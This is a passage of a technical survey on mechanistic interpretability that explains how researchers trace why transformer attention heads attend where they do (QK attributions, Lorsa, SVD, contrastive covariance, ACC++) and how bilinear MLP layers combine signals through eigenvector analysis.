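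Another option is to change the model so that there is less competition to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* trained a model further so that most attention shares became exactly zero. Accounting for 90% of the traced influence in this model took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. The explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

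### Learning the pairs, or replacing the layer

Nothing in the training of an ordinary sparse dictionary favours features that interact simply inside a head. Bilinear sparse dictionary learning trains for the interaction itself. It learns one set of features for queries and another for keys, and judges them by how well they reproduce the head's attention pattern. A difference between two scores that are both far too low to attract attention therefore costs nothing. A second stage learns a mask over the table of pairs, so that the score becomes

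z_q^T (M ⊙ mask) z_k,

where z_q and z_k are the feature strengths and M holds the pair weights. A penalty on the mask pushes most entries to zero, and the pairs that survive are the explanation. Kamath and colleagues cite earlier work with a mask of this kind as a close relative of their own method.

A stricter version allows each query feature only one partner. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call this QK diagonalization in *Progress on Attention*, and they ask readers to treat their results as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting. When each partner was a single direction, they struggled to match the attention patterns of real heads with a reasonable number of active features. In almost every variant, around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match, and adding more features didn't help. The rest stayed inactive or cancelled one another out. The induction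 features were often easy to understand, and some matched surnames or words for directions. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that single directions were too narrow and moved on to pairs with several dimensions.

The same report introduces multi-token transcoders, which describe what attention moves between tokens. Each feature has an encoder that detects something at the source token, a fixed mixture of the layer's own attention patterns that carries it to the destination token, and a decoder that writes the result there. Many of the 100,000 features on an 18-layer model were easy to interpret. One attends to surprises, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Restricting each feature to a single head usually required two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, which suggests that some behaviours are spread over several heads. But because the features use the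 model's own attention patterns, they can't explain how those patterns arise.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the whole attention layer with one that learns its own attention patterns and is trained to match the original layer's output. The replacement, called low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, has about 32,000 small heads in place of the 32 in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and 128 of them are active on any token. Each small head reads one direction from the tokens it attends to and writes one direction at the current token.

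In the sum "36+62=", three of these heads carry the number 36 to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to final digits from 4 to 6, and one to final digits from 6 to 8, and only 36 satisfies all three. He and colleagues also had a language model explain Lorsa heads and sparse autoencoder features from a smaller model, Pythia-160M, and scored the explanations. Lorsa did better in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

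He et al. also wanted each Lorsa head's QK circuit to compare single directions, but performance dropped as they reduced the number of dimensions. They kept the original number and made groups of heads share query and key weights, so the 32,000 heads have only 256 independent ways of determining where to attend. Most of the heads were inactive. Because training evaluates only the output, a Lorsa head may determine where to attend in a different way from the original layer.

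| Method | Source of the attention pattern | Reason it gives for attending |
|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | the model's own heads | pairs of dictionary features |
| Bilinear dictionary, QK diagonalization | learned features that imitate the model's pattern | learned pairs |
| Multi-token transcoder | a mixture of the model's own patterns | none |
| Lorsa | new heads that imitate the layer's output | pairs of features, in the new heads |

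Researchers now combine these tools. According to the news list of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* software, the team behind Lorsa introduced "complete replacement models" in February 2026, which use Lorsa alongside transcoders for the MLP layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* shows attribution graphs built this way for Qwen3-1.7B, including the feature pairs that contribute most to each attention node.

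### The same heads on ordinary text

A single prompt, such as one about Aunt Sally, shows only how a head behaves on similar text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for examining a head across a broad sample of text, with QK attributions available for any pair of tokens. The paper applies the tool to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a dictionary of 10 million features.

Looking at feature pairs made some heads clearer. One head seemed at first to perform ordinary induction, but in a poem it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The strongest pair was a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV side copied the line break as it would in literal induction, so the head differed from a simpler induction head only in its QK form, which matched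 sounds instead of words.

Gurnee and colleagues had studied another head for its role in measuring line width. On ordinary text, it also joins the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret", and the pieces of years, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the three digits after it. When the researchers tried each of these years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. QK attributions on individual examples had paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits, which suggested a rule for all of these years. The attributions didn't reveal the cutoff because correctly explaining individual examples doesn't establish a rule for untested ones.

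The head that selects multiple-choice answers also looked different, as none of the texts that activated it most contained a multiple-choice question. In sentiment classification and in dialogue, it used different features to match content that the model had marked as relevant with a token about to produce such content. One head can serve all these cases because its key-side weights take features that are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, such as "correct answer" and other markers of relevant content, and map them close together. Luger and colleagues lean towards calling this a single behaviour, but say they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

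The researchers got furthest with a head that attends to the odd one out. Given "Europe" and a list of countries, it attends to Zambia, the one outside Europe. They wrote 185 sentences that named five cities and claimed that all were in one country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The weights show how the head does this. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for cities elsewhere, so the head attends less to cities that match the country.

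On real text the rule explained less. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an "a", with an attention share of 0.87. The strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambian feature, which an earlier head had copied onto the "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Nobody could have guessed this from the tokens. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the share fell to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But the median share for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, and the rule alone doesn't explain that drop from 0.87. Luger and colleagues regard the rule as part of what the head does with places, and some of the texts that activate the head aren't about places.

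### Sorting features by their weights

Because the pair weights d_i^T W_QK d_j are fixed, a researcher can also compute them for every pair in a dictionary without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026) did this for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. They multiplied the direction that each feature writes by the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads and computed a score for every pair. They then applied softmax across each row, treating every feature in the dictionary as a token the head could attend to.

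Two kinds of feature stand out in such a table. A query specialist gives more than 95% of its attention, in at least one head, to the ten key features it attends to most. A key hub receives, in at least one head, an average of more than 25% of the attention of the ten query features that attend to it most.

| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
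| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.85% |

Hubs are rarer partly because the definition requires a key to win ten separate competitions. The percentages also depend on the cutoffs. If an average of 5% of the attention were enough, 27% of the features in Gemma-2-9B would count as hubs. A feature needs to qualify in only one head, so half the dictionary can count as specialists even though few features are specialised within any one head.

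Liu and Deng checked the labels by ablation. They ran Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the text that activated a feature most, removed the feature, and measured the change in the head where the weights predicted an effect. For comparison, they removed a feature of similar size that was active at the same token but was neither a specialist nor a hub in any head. Across the layers they tested, removing a specialist changed the attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the comparison feature. For hubs, the change in incoming attention was 9 to 37 times as large.

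These ratios are good evidence that the weights identify which features steer a head, but the experiment did not measure how much that steering matters to the model's output. The ratios are large partly because the comparison features have almost no effect. In absolute terms, removing a hub typically changed the average attention from later tokens by about 0.001, though that average covers dozens of tokens, many of which may never have attended to the hub.

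The simulated competition also differs from a real one because each key feature competes with the entire dictionary. In a text, a few hundred features are active, and they compete through the tokens that carry them. The scores contain no term for the distance between tokens. They also cover only the next layer, so a feature that a head reads five layers later appears unused.

The dictionary also affects the result. Liu and Deng point out that a larger dictionary may split one feature into several, each with a smaller score. The same would happen to a list of QK attributions. If a new dictionary replaced "name expected" in the invented example with three features a third as strong, its term of 3 would become three terms of 1. All three would rank below the "aunt" term, even though the head and its score had not changed. The dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 features and the one for Gemma-2-9B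 has 16,384, so some of the gap between 10% and 54% may come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

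## Can a head's rule be read without a feature dictionary?

A new dictionary can change the list of feature pairs for a head whose weights have stayed the same. It therefore makes sense to look for the head's rule in the weights themselves, but many of the numbers there mean nothing individually. Take any invertible matrix M, and replace W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with M^−T W_K, where M^−T is the transposed inverse of M. The QK form becomes

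(M W_Q)^T (M^−T W_K) = W_Q^T M^T M^−T W_K = W_Q^T W_K = W_QK.

For instance, if M doubles the first entry of every query, M^−T halves the first entry of every key, and every score stays the same. A researcher therefore can't learn anything from a large first entry in a query, because equivalent weights could make it small. Rotary position encoding allows fewer choices of M but still leaves some. The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way without changing W_OV. Only the products W_QK and W_OV are well defined.

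### Paired directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple pieces. For the QK form it gives

W_QK = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_i^T, so that x_q^T W_QK x_k = Σ_i σ_i (u_i^T x_q)(v_i^T x_k).

The u_i are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the v_i. The singular values σ_i are positive numbers, listed from largest to smallest. Each piece pairs a query-side direction with a key-side direction, and it adds to the score when the query token has a component along the first and the key token has a component along the second. A head with 128 query entries has at most 128 such pairs, far fewer than the 40,000 feature pairs from two tokens with 200 active features each.

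Suppose that the residual stream has only two dimensions and that W_QK has the rows (6, −4) and (8, 3). Its pairs are:

| Singular value | Query direction | Key direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| 5 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |

Let x_q be (−1, 2) and x_k be (1, 3). The pair with singular value 10 adds 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 to the score, and the pair with singular value 5 adds 5 × 2 × 3 = 30. The total is 40, and multiplying the vectors by the matrix directly gives the same score.

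The smaller singular value contributes three times as much here because these tokens have larger components along its directions. A singular value measures how strongly the head would respond to a pair of directions, but real text may seldom contain them. Even a large contribution may not affect attention. If every key has the same component along (1, 0), the first pair adds the same amount to every score, and softmax cancels it. *SVD-Attention* (2026) therefore examines whether real inputs use all of a head's pairs or whether some can be removed.

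The decomposition is unique only when all the singular values differ, and even then u_i and v_i can change sign together. The same-colour matrix r r^T + b b^T has two singular values of 1, and it can be written in another way:

r r^T + b b^T = p p^T + m m^T, where p = (r + b)/√2 and m = (r − b)/√2.

On the left, the head compares red with red and blue with blue. On the right, it compares what the colours have in common and what distinguishes them. Both descriptions fit the matrix equally well. When two singular values are close but unequal, the singular vector pairs are unique, but a small change in the weights can rotate them by a large angle. SVD also requires the singular vectors on each side to be orthogonal, so if a head reads two features whose directions are not orthogonal, no two singular vectors can match both exactly.

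Some heads have a much simpler structure. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) decomposed the QK form of a small trained head, with the token embeddings multiplied in, and found a first singular value of about 7,440 and a second of about 15. The query side hardly varied across tokens, and the paper calls the key side the "size direction". This head therefore ranks keys by size in nearly the same order for every query.

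*The self hating attention head*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a head in GPT-2 that attends from a word to related words but not to other versions of the same word, so "east" doesn't attend to "Eastern". A bilinear form can do this by combining a positive match with a negative one. Suppose related words share a direction c, each word also has its own direction, and the head adds 3 when c matches and subtracts 1 when the word's own direction matches. Related words then score 3, the word itself scores 2, and unrelated words score 0. In an SVD, the negative match would appear as a pair of singular vectors that point in opposite directions.

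Researchers have applied the same decomposition to vision models, where it has been more convenient than in language models. In 2024, Pan, Philip, Xie and Schwartz studied transformers that process image patches and proposed that the two sides of the decomposition "can be seen as pairs of interacting feature directions". A follow-up, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), found that in a model trained on labelled images, a few pairs with the largest singular values accounted for most of the interaction.

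### Do the pairs match features?

SVD is defined without reference to features, so any match between singular vectors and features needs an explanation. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, looked for one in a toy network that stored 20 features in ten dimensions. They added an attention head and trained it to attend when one chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the head had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors lined up with the two features. In a larger network, where the head had to recognise 20 pairs of features, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values reflected how much each pair was meant to count.

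They also proved what happens in the case of one pair. If the features that can occur in the query token are the columns of a matrix X, and x_1 is the one that matters, training leads to

u_1 ∝ (X X^T)^−1 x_1.

When the features are spread evenly over the space, u_1 points in the direction of x_1. When many other features are concentrated in one region, u_1 tilts away from them. In general, the singular vector is the direction that best detects the feature among the others, which can differ from the direction in which the model stores it. When the researchers made the toy features about as unevenly spread as those in GPT-2, as estimated with a sparse dictionary, the average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75.

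Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers tested a consequence. If a head attends because of a few features, and its singular vector pairs match features, then a few terms of the SVD should account for its relative attention, which is the score for one key minus the average score for the other keys. The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, in heads already known to help with this task, the contributions to relative attention became concentrated in a few terms as training went on. The concentration disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values, so a few large singular values can't explain it. The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values, which an analysis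 of only the top terms would miss.

Typically, one to four terms were enough to reach the full relative attention. This count can make the method look better than it is, because negative terms cancel positive ones. For example, terms of 5, 5, −4 and −4 total 2, so a single term exceeds the total even though all four matter. A second measure, based on the terms' absolute values, also showed growing concentration, so the trend is more reliable than the count. Some heads showed much less concentration, perhaps because they respond to more features.

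### Contrasting keys that match with keys that don't

SVD of the weights gives directions without labels. The method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Lee, Belinkov, Viégas and Wattenberg, instead starts with a property the researcher chooses and looks for the directions in which the head compares it.

Let q be a query vector and k a key vector, after multiplication by W_Q and W_K. For each query, the researcher takes one key k⁺ that has the same value of the property and another key k⁻ that has a different value. Everything else about the two keys should be the same. Averaging over many such triples gives

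ΔC = E[q k⁺^T] − E[q k⁻^T].

Suppose colour and size each take the value +1 or −1, independently and equally often. A query is colour × a + size × c, and a key is colour × b + size × d, where a, b, c and d are fixed vectors. If colour is the chosen property, it contributes a b^T to the average for matching keys and −a b^T to the average for the others. Size contributes the same to both averages and cancels, leaving ΔC = 2 a b^T. The SVD of this matrix recovers a on the query side and b on the key side. If a property takes up several dimensions, ΔC has a higher rank, and the method keeps enough singular vectors to account for 99% of the sum of the squared entries of ΔC.

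A large ΔC doesn't by itself show that the head uses the property, so the interventions are essential evidence. The average difference in score between matching and non-matching keys is the trace of ΔC (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is 2 a^T b in this example. If a and b were at right angles, the method would still find both directions, even though a colour match had no effect on the score.

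Lee and colleagues first tested the method on an attention head trained to look things up. Each of 16 items had two hidden codes and a label. The query contained one item's two codes in a different encoding, and the head had to retrieve that item's label. When the codes together took up fewer dimensions than the head had, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each. With a code of three binary digits, queries and keys fell on the corners of a cube. Swapping the correct item's codes with a random item's along the recovered key directions moved all the attention to the random item. Swaps along random directions had a much smaller effect.

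When the codes needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition and the method no longer recovered the right numbers. Even when the head had enough dimensions, a property defined by a researcher didn't always match a unit the head used, because the head split a code into independent coordinates and compared them separately.

In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, they then studied "filter heads", which pick out the members of a category from a list. They wrote 2,000 prompts that listed items such as fruits, animals and vehicles and then asked for one category. Keys from tokens in that category counted as matching, and keys from all other items as non-matching. For each of five categories, ΔC had rank one. Replacing the keys' components in the resulting five dimensions shifted attention from, say, fruits to animals, far more than the same replacement in five random dimensions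 did. Some attention did not move, so the head also responds to something outside these directions.

A harder test was binding, or keeping track of which things belong together. The prompts put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked, for example, which box the jam was in. A model can find the answer by position (the jam came second, so take the second box) or by name (take the box mentioned with "jam"). To isolate position, the researchers kept the queried object the same, shuffled the order and contrasted the box in the matching position with the others. To isolate the name, they replaced "jam" with "pen" in a copy of each prompt and contrasted the two corresponding boxes.

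Position usually took up two or three dimensions, and the name took up nine or ten. Intervening on either set moved some of the attention to a different box, and intervening on both moved most of it. The position directions also worked for objects that the researchers had not used to find them. The researchers repeated the category and binding interventions in Qwen3-4B.

These directions can also divide up a score. The query splits into its projection onto the position directions, the projection of what remains onto the name directions, and a remainder:

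q = q_position + q_name + q_rest.

Multiplying each part by a key gives that part's share of the score. In one prompt, the name contributed more than the position, the position part also favoured a wrong box, and some of the score remained unexplained. If the two sets of directions overlap, the shares depend on which set the researcher removes first. They also depend on the arbitrary matrix M, because orthogonal projection gives a different answer once M has stretched the query space. Two sets of weights with identical scores can therefore divide those scores differently. The total score and the average effect of a match don't depend on M.

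### Tracing the cause of attention

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents a method that, unlike contrastive covariance, doesn't need a guess about the property. The method, attention-causal communication (ACC), is the predecessor of ACC++ and starts from a single case of attention on one prompt. Their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, states the problem as finding the fewest earlier parts of the model and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended if those parts had not written to that subspace.

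For a text with n tokens, the relative attention on key k is

r_k = s_qk − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} s_qj.

This is linear, so it can be divided exactly among the singular vector pairs. Franco and Crovella choose the smallest set of pairs whose terms add up to r_k. The residual stream is a sum of everything written to it, so they then choose the smallest set of earlier heads, MLP layers and embeddings whose contributions in those directions also add up to r_k. The signals are what these parts write in the chosen directions.

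Removing the signals brings r_k down to zero or below. The guarantee follows from the convexity of the exponential function, which implies that

A_qk ≤ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−r_k)).

At r_k = 0 the right side is 1/n. In a text of 20 tokens, the head can give this key at most 5% of its attention, which is what the key would get if the head attended to all tokens equally.

The guarantee covers one head and one pair of tokens, with the rest of the head's input held fixed. It doesn't ensure that the model's answer will change, since a later head may take over, as seemed to happen with induction in Claude. It also works in only one direction, because a key can get little attention while its relative attention is still positive. Suppose the chosen key scores 1 and two others score 3 and −3. The chosen key's relative attention is 1, but it gets only 12% of the attention, already below an equal share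 of one third. ACC would keep searching for signals to remove, which helps explain why it includes parts that ACC++, with its exact treatment of softmax, can leave out.

The experiments covered three tasks: naming the recipient in the Mary and John sentences, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, and naming a year later than a given one. ACC found small subspaces, and its circuits agreed with published ones about as well as circuits from methods that need altered prompts. But the circuits had many nodes. On the Mary and John task, Franco and colleagues measured an average of 123 in Pythia-160M, 205 in GPT-2 Small and 688 in Gemma-2 2B. When they repeated the intervention experiments with ACC++, removing the signals changed performance on this task more than removing random ones did, even though the altered residual stream vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals.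 So a small part of the vector strongly affects these heads and, at least on this task, the answer.

Many heads put most of their attention on one default token, an "attention sink", when nothing else is relevant. Using ACC, Franco and Crovella traced this behaviour to "control signals", which they had not been looking for. Some of the singular vectors involved are nearly identical in several heads, and studying one head at a time would miss that coordination.

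ACC++ has since shown how much the cause of a head's attention can depend on the prompt's wording. One head in GPT-2 copies the recipient's name to the end of sentences such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". In this example, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", which the copying head uses to attend to that name. When the recipient is named first, that signal would mark the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The labels are only suggestive, but the signals differ measurably, which shows that one W_QK can support different rules on prompts that look like the same task.

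### Heads that copy

Singular vectors can also describe an OV map, pairing a direction that the head reads with one that it writes. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses them to interpret the heads of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, without running any images through it. According to *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), information passes between two tokens when they match a strong pair of QK directions and the source token also has a component along a strong OV input direction.

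Whether a head copies is a question about the relation between what it reads and what it writes, and for this eigenvalues are more useful. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the OV map by the embedding and unembedding matrices, giving

W_U W_OV W_E.

Each entry of this matrix shows how attending to one token changes the model's score for another as the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so it has to be summarized. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a combination of tokens that raises its own scores. It might contrast plural words with singular ones, so that attending to a plural makes other plurals more likely. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that positive eigenvalues clearly predominated in 10 of the 12 heads, which agreed with their inspection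 of the entries.

Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2. But attending to A lowers A's score by 1 and raises B's by 3, while attending to B lowers A's score by 2 and raises B's by 4, so the head promotes B whichever token it attends to. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so a positive total guarantees only that tokens raise their own scores on average. "Copying" is also a loose idea. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense rather than tokens.

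### Two heads working together

Multiplying weights can also show how one head's output affects where a later head attends. Suppose an earlier head attends from each token to the one before it. At position k it adds W_OV⁽¹⁾ x_{k−1} to the residual stream. Leaving out other layers, the later head's score is

x_q^T W_QK⁽²⁾ (x_k + W_OV⁽¹⁾ x_{k−1}) = x_q^T W_QK⁽²⁾ x_k + x_q^T (W_QK⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾) x_{k−1}.

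The last term compares the current token with the token before the key. If the product W_QK⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾ gives high scores to identical tokens, the later head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. If the later head's OV map copies the token it attends to, the model predicts that token next. This behavior is called induction, and it requires both heads.

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. The heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. In all the induction heads, the relevant QK product and the OV map had strongly positive eigenvalues. The researchers had picked these heads partly because the QK product was large, but a large product need not have positive eigenvalues, so checking the eigenvalues still tested the explanation.

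This arrangement is called K-composition because the earlier head changes the later head's keys. In Q-composition it changes the queries. In V-composition it changes what the later head copies, and the product W_OV⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾ acts like the OV map of a single "virtual" head. Removing the virtual heads made little difference in the two-layer model. To find pairs of heads that work together, Elhage and colleagues used a composition score, which for K-composition is

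‖W_QK⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾‖ / (‖W_QK⁽²⁾‖ ‖W_OV⁽¹⁾‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A software bug affected their published chart of these scores, which they later corrected.

The score has a deeper weakness in larger models, because it averages over everything the two heads read and write. Two heads might each have 64 equally strong directions in a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If the later head reads exactly one direction that the earlier head writes, the score is 1/64, or about 0.016. Two heads with random directions would score about 0.036, so a perfect but narrow connection would look weaker than chance.

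*Talking Heads* (2024) reports that composition scores have been hard to interpret outside toy models, and uses SVD to look for narrow connections between heads in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) uses SVD to trace what feeds into two heads in GPT-2 that copy names. Comparing these two heads' input with the full output of every earlier head gave high similarities for many heads and didn't reveal the connections already known from experiments. Using only the relevant singular vectors removed much of the noise, and two of the heads known to be connected stood out.

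Products of attention matrices follow only the direct route from one head to another. In an ordinary transformer, MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters, can read the earlier head's output and add something new before the later head reads it. ACC++ can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what made the layer write it.

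## How do gated layers combine two signals?

To explain what made an MLP layer write a signal, a researcher has to get past the layer's nonlinearity. Multiplying weight matrices together isn't enough, because the effects of two signals on a nonlinear layer don't simply add up. Gated layers multiply two readings of the same input, and in the simplest of them this multiplication is the only nonlinear step:

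Bilinear(x) = W_down ((W x) ⊙ (V x)).

This bilinear layer is SwiGLU without the SiLU function, and it performed almost as well in Shazeer's comparison. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) argued that such layers are easier to analyse than ordinary MLP layers because linear algebra describes them exactly, even though their output isn't a linear function of their input.

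### One neuron and its two eigenvalues

Let w and v be one neuron's rows of W and V, written as column vectors. The neuron's activation is

(w^T x)(v^T x) = x^T (w v^T) x.

This has the form of an attention score between a token and itself, so only the symmetric part of the matrix affects the result. The activation is therefore x^T Q x, where

Q = ½ (w v^T + v w^T).

A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and unit eigenvectors e_i at right angles to one another, so the activation is a weighted sum of squares:

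x^T Q x = Σ_i λ_i (e_i^T x)².

The smallest example is a neuron that multiplies two inputs, x_1 and x_2. Here w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so Q has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvalues are +½, with an eigenvector along (1, 1), and −½, with an eigenvector along (1, −1). The sum of squares becomes

x_1 x_2 = ¼ (x_1 + x_2)² − ¼ (x_1 − x_2)².

If x_1 is 4 and x_2 is 0, the two terms are 4 and −4, which cancel. If both inputs are 4, the terms are 16 and 0. Neither input has an effect on its own, because the diagonal entries of Q, which multiply x_1² and x_2², are both zero. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector would wrongly conclude that x_1 alone could activate the neuron.

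A neuron has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, (w^T v + |w||v|)/2 and (w^T v − |w||v|)/2. They are equal and opposite when w and v are perpendicular, as in the example. When w = v, one is zero and the neuron squares a single reading.

Squaring discards signs, so inputs of −4 and −4 also give 16. This makes the bilinear layer an unusual gate. A SwiGLU gate closes when its reading is strongly negative, whereas a bilinear gate closes only near zero, and a negative reading reverses the sign of the other signal. Adding constants b and c to the two readings also gives the neuron linear terms:

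(w^T x + b)(v^T x + c) = x^T Q x + (c w + b v)^T x + bc.

### Choosing an output direction

A layer has thousands of neurons, and each entry of its output mixes all of them. The complete rule is a third-order tensor, an array with three indices where a matrix has two:

B_kij = Σ_a (W_down)_ka Q_ij^(a),

where Q^(a) is the matrix of neuron a. The entry B_kij says how much the product x_i x_j contributes to output entry k. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs there are about 134 million such entries, too many to read. A researcher therefore chooses an output direction u and adds up the tensor's slices B_k, weighted by the entries of u. This leaves one symmetric matrix:

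Q_u = Σ_k u_k B_k, so that u^T Bilinear(x) = x^T Q_u x = Σ_i λ_i (e_i^T x)².

In the last layer, u can be the unembedding direction of a token or an image class. In a middle layer, it can be the direction a sparse dictionary uses to detect a feature in the layer's output. If there are no candidates for u, a researcher can flatten the tensor into a matrix and take directions from its SVD.

The eigenvectors of Q_u are input patterns, ranked in importance by the size of their eigenvalues λ_i. An input with a large component along an eigenvector raises the output along u if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if negative. If there is a feature dictionary for the layer's input, d_i^T Q_u d_j is the weight for a pair of features, just as d_i^T W_QK d_j is for an attention head. No softmax follows, so these weights account exactly for the layer's output along u, apart from the dictionary's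 reconstruction error.

### Digits, overfitting and attacks

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) developed this analysis from an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024). It began with small image classifiers with an embedding, one bilinear layer and an output layer. One set learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and another clothing.

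Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each class were large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret but generally matched shapes that count against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. Models trained separately had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

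Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a public interpretability challenge with a known answer. The model had to label an image "true" if it resembled either one particular image of a 1 or that image's negative. The method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, so they trained a bilinear model on the same task. For the difference between "true" and "false", they found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector resembled the target image. Because the layer squares the match between the input and the eigenvector, this single pattern detects both the image and its negative. Two weaker eigenvectors appeared to be overfitted to the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

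Digit models trained without regularisation also showed overfitting, with eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. The paper's main text states that noise also reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but the measurements in its appendix show that noise increases the number and weight decay reduces it.

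The researchers then used the eigenvectors to design attacks, without training anything or running the model. Each attack adds a fixed pattern, called a mask, to every image, in this case to make the model classify the images as 3s. An eigenvector for 3 would be a poor mask because it overlaps with the eigenvectors of other digits, so they computed a pattern whose dot product is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in a selected set. This mask doesn't look like a 3, but it lowered accuracy and increased misclassification as 3 far more than the same mask with its pixels shuffled. For the model without regularisation, a mask confined to rarely used edge pixels also worked. The experiment shows that the model relies on these patterns, but it doesn't show how the attack compares with standard ones, because shuffled masks are a weak baseline.

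### A circuit for "not good"

In a language model, the interesting outputs of a middle layer are features. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters on short children's stories, using bilinear layers in place of SwiGLU. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the layers' inputs and outputs. One output feature they examined is active on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the probability of "good", "safe" and "nice".

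The output feature's matrix Q_u has the pattern of the product x_1 x_2. Input features for negative sentiment have strong positive weights with input features for negation, but almost no weight with themselves. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature has similar components along both eigenvectors, so its two contributions cancel. When a negation feature is also present, the component along the positive eigenvector grows and the output feature becomes active. The weights therefore show that the layer needs both "not" and "bad" to predict something good.

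The two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature is active. The higher correlation leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit.

They then tested how many eigenvectors are needed to approximate a typical feature, in this model and in two models with 162 and 335 million parameters trained on web text. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and with two, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only tokens where the feature is active, and correlations were generally lower elsewhere, so they don't show that the approximation predicts when a feature stays off.

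A poorly trained dictionary can make a simple layer look complicated. In a separate test, Pearce and colleagues trained a dictionary four times as wide for 16 times as long. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the dictionary's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Outside the last layer, the output directions come from such dictionaries, so the method isn't fully independent of data.

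Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU, at least at this model size. After the same number of passes through the stories, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear result. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same, at 1.337 and 1.336, because the bilinear layer runs faster.

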